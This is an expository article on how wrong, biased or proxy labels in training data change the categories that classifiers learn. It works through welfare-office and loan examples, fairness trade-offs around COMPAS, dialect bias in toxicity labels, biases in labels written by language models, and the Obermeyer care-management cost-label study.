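# How errors in training data shape the categories that learned classification systems form

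## How a classifier gets its categories from labelled examples

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a scan as tumour or no tumour, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, treat, detain or investigate. Programmers once wrote the rules by hand, but most classifiers now derive them from labelled examples, which are past cases with a recorded answer. Computer scientists call this supervised learning.

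The categories a classifier learns depend on its training examples. Training still produces categories if some of the labels are wrong, if the examples come from a different population than the one the program will classify, or if the list of categories fits the cases poorly. But those categories differ from the ones the designers intended, and the program's outputs may not show the difference.

### From examples to a rule

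A welfare office might have 1,000 past applications for a benefit and want to identify which future ones contain serious errors. Each past application is an example, made up of features and a label. The features are the facts the classifier may use, such as reported income, household size, and whether the income changes from month to month. The label is the recorded answer, which is 1 if a caseworker noted a serious error and 0 if not. The designers choose a general form for the rule and leave some numbers in it open. Training searches for values of those numbers that make the loss, a measure of how far the rule's outputs are from the labels, as small as possible.

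Suppose the rule uses a single feature, whether the applicant's income fluctuates. It does for 300 applicants, and caseworkers recorded a serious error in 180 of their applications. Of the 700 applicants with steady incomes, 70 have a recorded error. The rule must give one score, s, to everybody in the first set. With the squared loss, a common choice, each application adds the square of the difference between its label and its score, so the total for the 300 is

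180 × (1 − s)² + 120 × s²

This is smallest at s = 0.6, the share of 1s among the labels. The same calculation for the 700 gives 0.1. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that in general the score with the lowest squared loss for each combination of features is the frequency of positive outcomes among cases with that combination. Real systems have so many features that most combinations never occur in the data, and training has to approximate these frequencies from similar cases.

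A threshold turns the score into a decision. If a needless check costs the office as much as a missed error, the office does best by flagging every application that scores above 1/2. In general, the best threshold is the cost of a needless check divided by the sum of the two costs. If a missed error were more than nine times as costly as a needless check, the threshold would drop below 0.1 and the office would flag every application.

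### Target concept, label and learned category

The office now uses "serious error" for three different things. The target concept, which the designers want the system to recognise, is an application with a mistake large enough to change what the applicant should receive. The label is what a caseworker wrote down. The learned category is the set of applications that the trained rule groups together, which here, with a threshold of 1/2, are the applications from people whose income fluctuates. The technical vocabulary does not help to distinguish these. For example, *Classification* uses "label" for both the recorded answer in the training data and the classifier's output.

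Changing the example shows which of the three governs training. Suppose that only 120 of the 300 applications really contained serious errors, and that caseworkers wrongly recorded another 60 as containing them. The correct score is then 0.4. But the loss compares scores with the recorded labels, and it is 84 for a score of 0.4 and 72 for a score of 0.6, so training settles on 0.6. At a threshold of 1/2, the office flags all 300 applications, whereas with correct labels it would have flagged none. The true contents of the forms affect the calculation only through what the caseworkers recorded. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

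Collecting more applications would not help, since 10,000 forms labelled the same way would still yield 0.6. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes this point about badly chosen labels in general. It borrows from measurement theory, which calls the target concept a construct and treats the label as one way of measuring it. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the construct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) uses the same theory to recommend that developers treat labels as approximations from the start, ask how what the labels record differs from what users care about, and account for the difference when they report accuracy.

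A neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, turns features into a score through its inner layers. Each input produces a pattern of activity in those layers, and this pattern is the network's representation of the case. Two networks can sort every application the same way and still represent the applications differently, so researchers have developed methods for examining representations directly.

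### Where the data can go wrong

The simplest fault is label error, where the caseworker ticks the wrong box. These errors often lean in one direction. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, so a program trained on the employer's hiring records learns to do the same. Designers use a proxy label when nobody recorded the quantity of interest. For example, they may use the money the office reclaimed in place of the errors applicants made. In an unbalanced sample, some group supplies very few of the examples, so the fitted rule mostly reflects everyone else.

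Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases somebody selected earlier. If an office investigated 200 applications and filed the other 800 unread, it has no outcomes for those 800. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a general obstacle for decision aids, because the record contains only the result of the action taken. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the target concept. For example, a grey margin is a shortcut if most of the faulty forms happened to pass through one scanner that leaves it.

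A dataset's taxonomy, the list of categories it allows, can be flawed before anyone labels an example. If an office lets its caseworkers label cases only "correct" or "fraudulent", even careful caseworkers will mislabel honest mistakes, because neither label fits them.

### Proxy features

Designers who worry about discrimination often delete the sensitive trait, such as ethnicity, from the features, but this alone seldom achieves much. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a postcode is a proxy feature, an input that reveals a trait left out of the data. (A proxy label is different because it replaces the answer the classifier is meant to learn.) *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, uses a simulation to show why removing a race column is not enough when the ZIP code stays in.

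No single feature has to reveal much about the deleted trait. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female. That correlation is useless for guessing one person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such hints, and together they can identify gender with considerable accuracy. If the deleted trait helped to predict the labels, training on the remaining features tends to produce nearly the same rule as before. Prince and Schwarcz (2023), writing on discrimination law, point out that a firm may discriminate by proxy without intending to, knowing only that some neutral-looking practice produces good results. The firm Evolv predicted which employees would soon quit, and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, it dropped the feature because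 residential segregation can tie distance to race, while other companies went on using it.

Deleting further features until none reveals the group can also remove the information needed to predict the outcome. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that when outcomes are more frequent in one group than in the other, features that carry no information about the group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding features generally improves prediction of the label but can worsen prediction of the target concept when the two differ.

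### Measuring the errors

Now suppose all 1,000 labels are correct and the applicants belong to two groups of 500, A and B. The office flags every application with a score of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Flagged, serious error | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Flagged, no serious error | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged, serious error | 30 | 40 | 70 |
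| Not flagged, no serious error | 270 | 360 | 630 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 10% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of sound applications that the office flags, 120 out of 750, or 16 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applications that are sound, 120 out of 300, or 40 percent. The two are easy to confuse because they differ only in the denominator. An applicant who filled in the form correctly has reason to care about the false positive rate. A caseworker reviewing flagged forms wants to know the false discovery rate, or its complement, the positive predictive value, which is 60 percent here. The false negative rate is the share of seriously wrong applications that the office does not flag, 70 out of 250.

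A score is calibrated if it matches how often errors occur. Here, 60 percent of applications with a score of 0.6 contain a serious error, as do 10 percent of those with a score of 0.1. In this table, that holds for each group separately. The rule is still more than twice as likely to flag a sound application from group A as a sound one from group B, even though it treats the groups alike by this standard and does not use group membership as an input.

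### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The gap follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applications that contain a serious error. The office correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. With a false discovery rate of FDR, each correct flag comes with FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of sound applications, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

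FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published this identity in terms of the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it does whenever their base rates differ. For base rates of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.3/0.7 for one group and 0.2/0.8 for the other. The groups' false positive rates must then differ too, unless the rule produces no false positives or identifies no actual positives.

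Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They required calibration within each group and the same average score across groups for people with the same true answer. Both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If m₁ is the average score for people who belong in the category, m₀ is the average for people who do not, and p is a group's base rate, then the group's overall average is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Calibration requires this to equal p. When two groups have different base rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone who belongs must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

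The dispute that prompted both papers concerned COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high score predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63 percent of higher-risk Black defendants and 59 percent of higher-risk white defendants had a new arrest. Both sides' figures were correct. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data were re-arrested, a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

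The numbers did contain a mistake that neither side had noticed, and it distorted some measures but not others. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed defendants it could not follow for two years, but only those with no new arrest, so it wrongly kept 998 people who had been re-arrested. Removing them lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent, and the predictive values to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest.

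An institution can still choose which inequality to accept. The welfare office could equalise both error rates by checking a random 80 percent or so of group A's high scorers, and all of group B's high scorers plus a random one in eleven of its low scorers. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 18 percent and a false negative rate of 36 percent. But 53 percent of flags would be wrong in group B, compared with 40 percent in group A, and the office would check some applicants but not others with identical scores. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal can produce more false negatives. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were arrested again to bring Black defendants' false positive rate down to that of white defendants in this way.

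Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that few practitioners need exact equality. With a small tolerance and a moderate difference in base rates, they found many possible models that keep all three measures close, and they confirmed this on five real datasets. In the benefit example, this is possible in principle. If the office flagged 150 applications in group A and 98 of them contained serious errors, each of the three rates would be within about five points of group B's. Only 60 percent of the applications flagged by the one-feature rule contain serious errors, so the office would need a better predictor for group A. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. The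 two results are compatible, and which matters more depends on how large a gap people will accept.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to penalties, an institution could first equalise the error rates and then adjust each group's penalties until both groups behave alike, which would remove the conflict between fairness criteria. The same decision would then carry different consequences for members of different groups. The method also works only where penalties can change behaviour, which is plausible for tax compliance but much less so for illness or an honest mistake on a form.

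Smola and Smola are more pessimistic about checklists of any kind. They proved that, even with equal base rates, a system can pass every test on a finite list while some further test would show a difference between the groups. Their standard is strict because they count any difference in the groups' data as potentially unfair, even one that nobody would mind.

Which measure should take priority depends more on how the flag is used than on the mathematics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician will interpret. If the welfare office stops payments for eight weeks on every flagged application, people in group A who made no serious error lose, on average, about one more week of payments than such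 people in group B. If a flag leads to a helpful phone call, the main concern is the 40 percent in group B whose errors go unnoticed.

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct, and an office can count only what it has on record. Chouldechova names this as a key limitation of her analysis. The COMPAS data record arrests, and US police at the time cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. Hardt and Recht go further and call fairness criteria of this type meaningless or misleading when the label itself is the source of the discrimination. In the version of the benefit example with 60 wrong labels, the office's records would show a false discovery rate of 40 percent, while the real rate would be 60 percent.

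## Random and systematic errors in labels

A caseworker may tick the wrong box because she is tired, or because she is quicker to suspect some applicants than others. Errors are random if all cases of the same true class are equally likely to be mislabeled. They are systematic if some kinds of case or some groups of people are mislabeled more often than others. Both kinds of error can change the category a classifier learns, and the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how large the change will be.

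### How wrong labels move the threshold

Positives are the cases that truly belong in the category, and negatives are the rest. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues use the term class-conditional noise for errors in which annotators mislabel each positive with probability a and each negative with probability b. They assume that a + b is less than 1, so a positive is still more likely than a negative to be labeled positive.

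Let η be the true chance that a case with certain features is positive. A positive label can come from a true positive that the annotator labelled correctly or from a true negative that the annotator got wrong, so the observed chance of a positive label is

(1 − a) × η + b × (1 − η) = b + (1 − a − b) × η

A well-trained classifier reproduces the frequencies of the labels, so its score approaches this quantity rather than η. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that the relation between the two is linear. Wrong labels of this kind compress all scores into the range from b to 1 − a but leave their order unchanged.

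The trouble starts when a threshold turns scores into decisions. With a threshold of 1/2, the rule puts a case in the category if b + (1 − a − b) × η is greater than 0.5, which means

η > (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b)

If annotators mislabel 20 percent of each class, a and b are both 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The rule sorts every case exactly as it would have with perfect labels. If annotators instead miss 40 percent of the positives and make no mistakes with the negatives, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The learned category then contains only cases at least 83 percent likely to belong. The rule changes only in the second example, although annotators get 20 percent of all labels wrong in both when half of the cases are positive.

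In the benefit example with 60 wrong labels, caseworkers recorded a third of the sound applications from people with fluctuating incomes as containing serious errors. Here a is 0 and b is 1/3, which lowers the effective threshold to 0.25. These applicants' true chance of an error was 0.4, which is above that threshold, so the office flagged all of them.

Equal error rates are harmless only at a threshold of 1/2. An office that considers a missed error nine times as bad as a needless check uses a threshold of 0.1. If the error rates a and b are both 0.2, no application can score below 0.2, so the office will flag all of them.

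A classifier can withstand far more random error when there are more than two categories, because the wrong labels are divided among several categories. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that if wrong labels fall evenly on the other categories, the tipping point for c categories comes when a share (c − 1)/c of the labels is wrong, which is 50 percent for two categories and 99.9 percent for 1,000. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that the best classifier for labels containing errors is also the best for the correct labels exactly when, for every kind of case, the most likely true category is still the most frequent label.

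### Random labels and neural networks

These results describe a classifier that averages over many similar cases. A large neural network can also memorise the labels one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their networks still learned to reproduce these labels, and several networks did so without error. Because the labels had no relation to the photographs, the networks did no better than guessing on new ones, with about 10 percent correct. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95 percent of about a million random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and the error rate on new photographs rose steadily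 with the share of random labels.

The experiment undermined theories that networks work on new data because their capacity to fit noise is limited. It did not show that networks trained on partly wrong labels are useless, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against that interpretation.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks could still learn to classify images when random labels far outnumbered correct ones. They kept every correctly labelled image and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still recognised 91 percent of handwritten digits, even though the training labels were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85 percent with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five, the correct category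 was among the network's top five guesses about 70 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, while Rolnick and colleagues kept them all and found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Their network also needed more data to tolerate more random labels. To recognise 90 percent of the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The formula shows why more data helps. If a and b are both 0.2, a true chance of 0.6 appears as 0.56, and distinguishing 0.56 from 0.5 takes nearly three times as many examples as distinguishing 0.6 from 0.5.

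Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely suffered as long as the correct label remained the most frequent by at least a small margin. But in all their experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the image's true category, not on anything else in the image.

### Errors in benchmark datasets

Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, public datasets with a reserved set of test examples. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used benchmarks. They used a trained model to find examples whose labels it gave a low probability. They then showed each of these examples to five crowdworkers, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a random sample. They counted a label as wrong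 if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

By this count, an average of 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8 percent. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag as likely errors.

Most of the errors followed a pattern. An annotator is more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, and such confusions recur. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, random errors harmed larger networks less than small ones, but larger networks were also better at learning these patterns. On the mislabelled test images, larger models predicted the original wrong label more often and the corrected one less often. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of the models. However,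 Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet were six percentage points higher, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50. Many working datasets are less carefully made than ImageNet, so the model with the best test score may not be the most accurate.

### When annotators mislabel one group

The formula applies separately to each group of people. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes label bias with four probabilities, an a and a b for each of two groups. Its example is a lender who turns down some people from a poor neighbourhood even though they could have repaid.

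Suppose loan officers labelled past applicants as creditworthy or not. They labelled applicants from most areas correctly, but labelled 40 percent of the creditworthy applicants from one poor neighbourhood as not creditworthy. The table shows the scores a classifier would learn from these labels. The last column assumes that no feature reveals an applicant's area, and that half of the applicants with each set of features come from the poor neighbourhood.

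| True chance of being creditworthy | Score in other areas | Score in the poor neighbourhood | Score if no feature reveals the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

If the features include a postcode, applicants from the poor neighbourhood need a true chance above 0.83 to get a loan, while applicants from other areas need one above 0.5. If no feature reveals the area, everyone needs a chance above 0.625. The classifier then treats the areas alike, but some applicants from other areas lose loans because of mistakes the officers made about other people.

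As in the benefit office, the records would hide the problem, because they list the applicants whom the officers misjudged as uncreditworthy.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested this on seven datasets, five of tables and two of medical images. They changed a share of the positive labels of one disadvantaged group to negative in the training data, and left the test data alone. They then measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that the classifier recognises. To see how strongly the features reveal the group, they trained a second classifier to guess it. They scored its guesses with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing at random and 1 for perfect separation. Five of their comparisons show the pattern:

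| Dataset and groups | AUC for guessing the group | Gap with no labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest images, women and men | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), women and men | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| German (credit), younger and older | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, Black and white | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
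| Folktables (employment), other and white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Wrong labels for a group open a wide gap when the features reveal who belongs to it. Otherwise the gap hardly changes, partly because the classifier also recognises fewer positives in the advantaged group, as in the last column of the loan example. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the role of proxy features in two datasets. As they removed the features most closely tied to the group one at a time, the wrong labels widened the gap less. The formula also explains the levelling off in the Adult data. Once annotators miss more than half of a group's positives, the effective threshold exceeds 1, and a classifier that can identify the group gains nothing by selecting anyone from it.

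The same experiments raise doubts about the common advice to collect more data on disadvantaged groups without checking the labels. In six of eight comparisons where 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels had been changed, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training than when it was included. This is weak evidence, since five of the six differences were smaller than their standard deviations. The experiments are also limited because Ceccon and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, including the arrest records in COMPAS, which may already reflect biased policing.

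### Dialect and toxicity labels

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and crowdworkers have labelled many of the training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.36 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

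They then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set marked 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on African American English (94 percent) than on white-aligned English (88 percent). Annotators had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that a classifier could score well by treating the dialect as a sign of offence. Race was not an input, but the text acted as a proxy for it, and the task cannot be done without the text.

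The correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The collectors of the smaller set had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets may not be typical of either dialect. An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They asked crowdworkers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone, and told some of them the tweet's likely dialect or encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. Without either prompt, workers answered "yes" for 42.5 percent of the African American English tweets. The figure fell to 33 percent with the dialect prompt and 30 percent with the race prompt. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, workers labeled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the speaker, and the annotators of the original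 datasets had seen only the words.

In the formula, these annotators have a higher b for tweets in African American English. If they mark 30 percent of the harmless tweets as offensive and miss none of the offensive ones, the effective threshold for that dialect falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

Other datasets show the same pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them. A 2022 study, described in the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the problem persists in toxic-bert, a popular free model,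 which on average scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English.

### Disagreement that is not error

The definition of a wrong label used so far, one that differs from the truth, doesn't fit questions that have no single true answer. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers without extra information said that 42.5 percent of the African American English tweets could offend someone, but that only 27 percent offended them personally. Both sets of answers can be honest and accurate, but training on them would produce different classifiers.

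Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separates such differences from mistakes. It treats each label as a measurement. An annotator's tendency to give the correct label for an item is a sum of four terms:

μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, and β is how hard the item is for everybody. ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ is momentary noise, such as fatigue. An S-shaped function converts the sum into a probability. For questions of judgement, the model adds a term δ to μ, which allows each annotator to have a personal truth for each item, so an annotator makes a mistake only when she departs from her own standard.

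The researchers applied the model to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators explained their labels for 500 items and, two months later, judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. With this data, an error can be defined either as a departure from the consensus or as a label that its own author later rejected.

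By the consensus definition, the odds of error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for unambiguous ones. That figure is partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. By the personal definition, ambiguity lowered the odds of error by about a third, so people tended to stand by their readings even when others read the sentence differently. Differences between annotators were also large (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the model's scale), while differences between items almost vanished (0.05).

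Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single shared truth. Their evidence favors this conclusion but does not settle it. When the annotators judged one another's labels, their judgments depended almost as much on the item as on who was judging. Some pairs agreed more than others, but they may have shared an interpretation, used the same shortcut, or understood the guidelines in the same way. Four people are also too few to show much about how annotators differ in general.

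Most datasets keep one label per example, usually the majority's. This removes errors if the minority was careless, but if the minority read the example differently, it removes their reading, and the classifier learns the standard of whichever group supplied more annotators. Having more people from the same pool label each example would only make the labels match that standard more closely.

### Labels written by language models

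Human labels are expensive, so researchers and companies increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that these models match or outperform crowdworkers on many relatively objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. But their errors have a different structure, because a single model applies the same tendency to every example in the dataset, whereas the personal tendencies of many human annotators partly cancel out.

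The direction of that tendency varies. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes older chat models that labelled too many posts as abusive, probably because their developers had trained them to be cautious. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three small open models labelled too many tweets about abortion as neutral. Across its tests, the worst distortions changed a label's share by 20 to 40 percentage points.

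In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments and told them to answer "No", "Neutral" or "Other" when in doubt. Compared with a human-calibrated reference, the models missed 79 percent of the hateful comments and 75 percent of the sarcastic ones. If every hateful comment were equally likely to be missed, a classifier trained on these labels could not score any comment above 0.21, so with a threshold of 1/2 it would never flag anything. But models are more likely to miss veiled hate than open insults, so the classifier would tend to learn a narrower category. The instructions probably caused much of the problem, but designers commonly give such instructions to make labels consistent.

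The four models agreed with one another most of the time, but high agreement can arise by chance. Two annotators who each answer "No" at random 98 percent of the time will agree on about 96 percent of the comments. For sarcasm, the models' agreement was about zero after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Dialect affects the labels language models give, as it affected the crowdworkers' labels. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and gave them to 19 models from nine organisations. Eighteen of the 19 called the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 called it angry more often, by 15 points, and called its author less hireable, by about 30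 points. A majority vote among models would not remove a bias that nearly all of them share. The texts were few and specific to the United States, and newer models have replaced many of those that Törnberg tested in early 2026.

Törnberg also ran a test that changed only the first name in a text, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. He suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for but left the less visible one. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that these models favour Black applicants, even though the same models marked applicants down for their dialect.

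Ordinary quality checks can miss label errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that wrong labels can distort later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are high. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that the choice of model and prompt wording changed how common a concept appeared and what the label effectively meant. The usual performance measures did not detect these changes.

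Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors in model-generated labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Even with the best models, about 31 percent of the conclusions were wrong, most often because the labels hid a real difference. The risk was no lower for tasks on which human annotators agreed, and careful wording of the prompt had almost no effect. When there was no real difference, tests using 100 human labels alone showed one about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for tests that mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

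## Labels that record something other than what was meant

Rechecking the records can catch a caseworker's mistake, but it does not help when a label accurately records the wrong thing. For example, a hospital that wants to find patients who need extra care may have billing records but no direct record of need, so the model's designers may train it to predict next year's bill. Cost is then a proxy label for need. Even if every bill is accurate, the model learns to find patients with high bills, who are not always the patients in greatest need.

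A proxy label is what a model learns to predict, while a proxy feature is one of the model's inputs. The same kind of quantity can be used for both. For example, a hospital might use last year's costs as a feature and next year's costs as the label.

For a yes-or-no target, a proxy label can shift the threshold just as systematic label error does. Suppose high medical cost is used as the label for high medical need, and 40 percent of the high-need patients in one group never become expensive because they cannot get appointments. The effect is the same as when loan officers misjudged 40 percent of the creditworthy applicants from a poor neighbourhood. A second loan officer could find those mistakes by rereading the applications, but rechecking the patients' bills would not reveal the problem, because the bills are correct.

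### The care-management study

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such scores to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores. The researchers had access to its inputs, its outputs and the label its developer had chosen, which is unusual for outsiders.

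The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems can't observe that benefit directly, so they assume that patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the developer used cost as a measure of need. The model used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered everyone above the 55th.

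The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The score was almost unbiased as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. Among those with the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was a heavily biased measure of illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. According to earlier medical studies, the gap in blood sugar alone implies a 30 percent difference in mortality.

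Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average cost was still higher ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more conditions (1.9 against 1.2). All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, and distrust between patients and doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately for both groups will underestimate illness in the group that receives less care for the same illness. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an early summary of the study, attributes the bias to the choice of label, which it distinguishes from mismeasurement of the label.

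To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing a white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so 46.5 percent is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

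Retraining gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who were Black |
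|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

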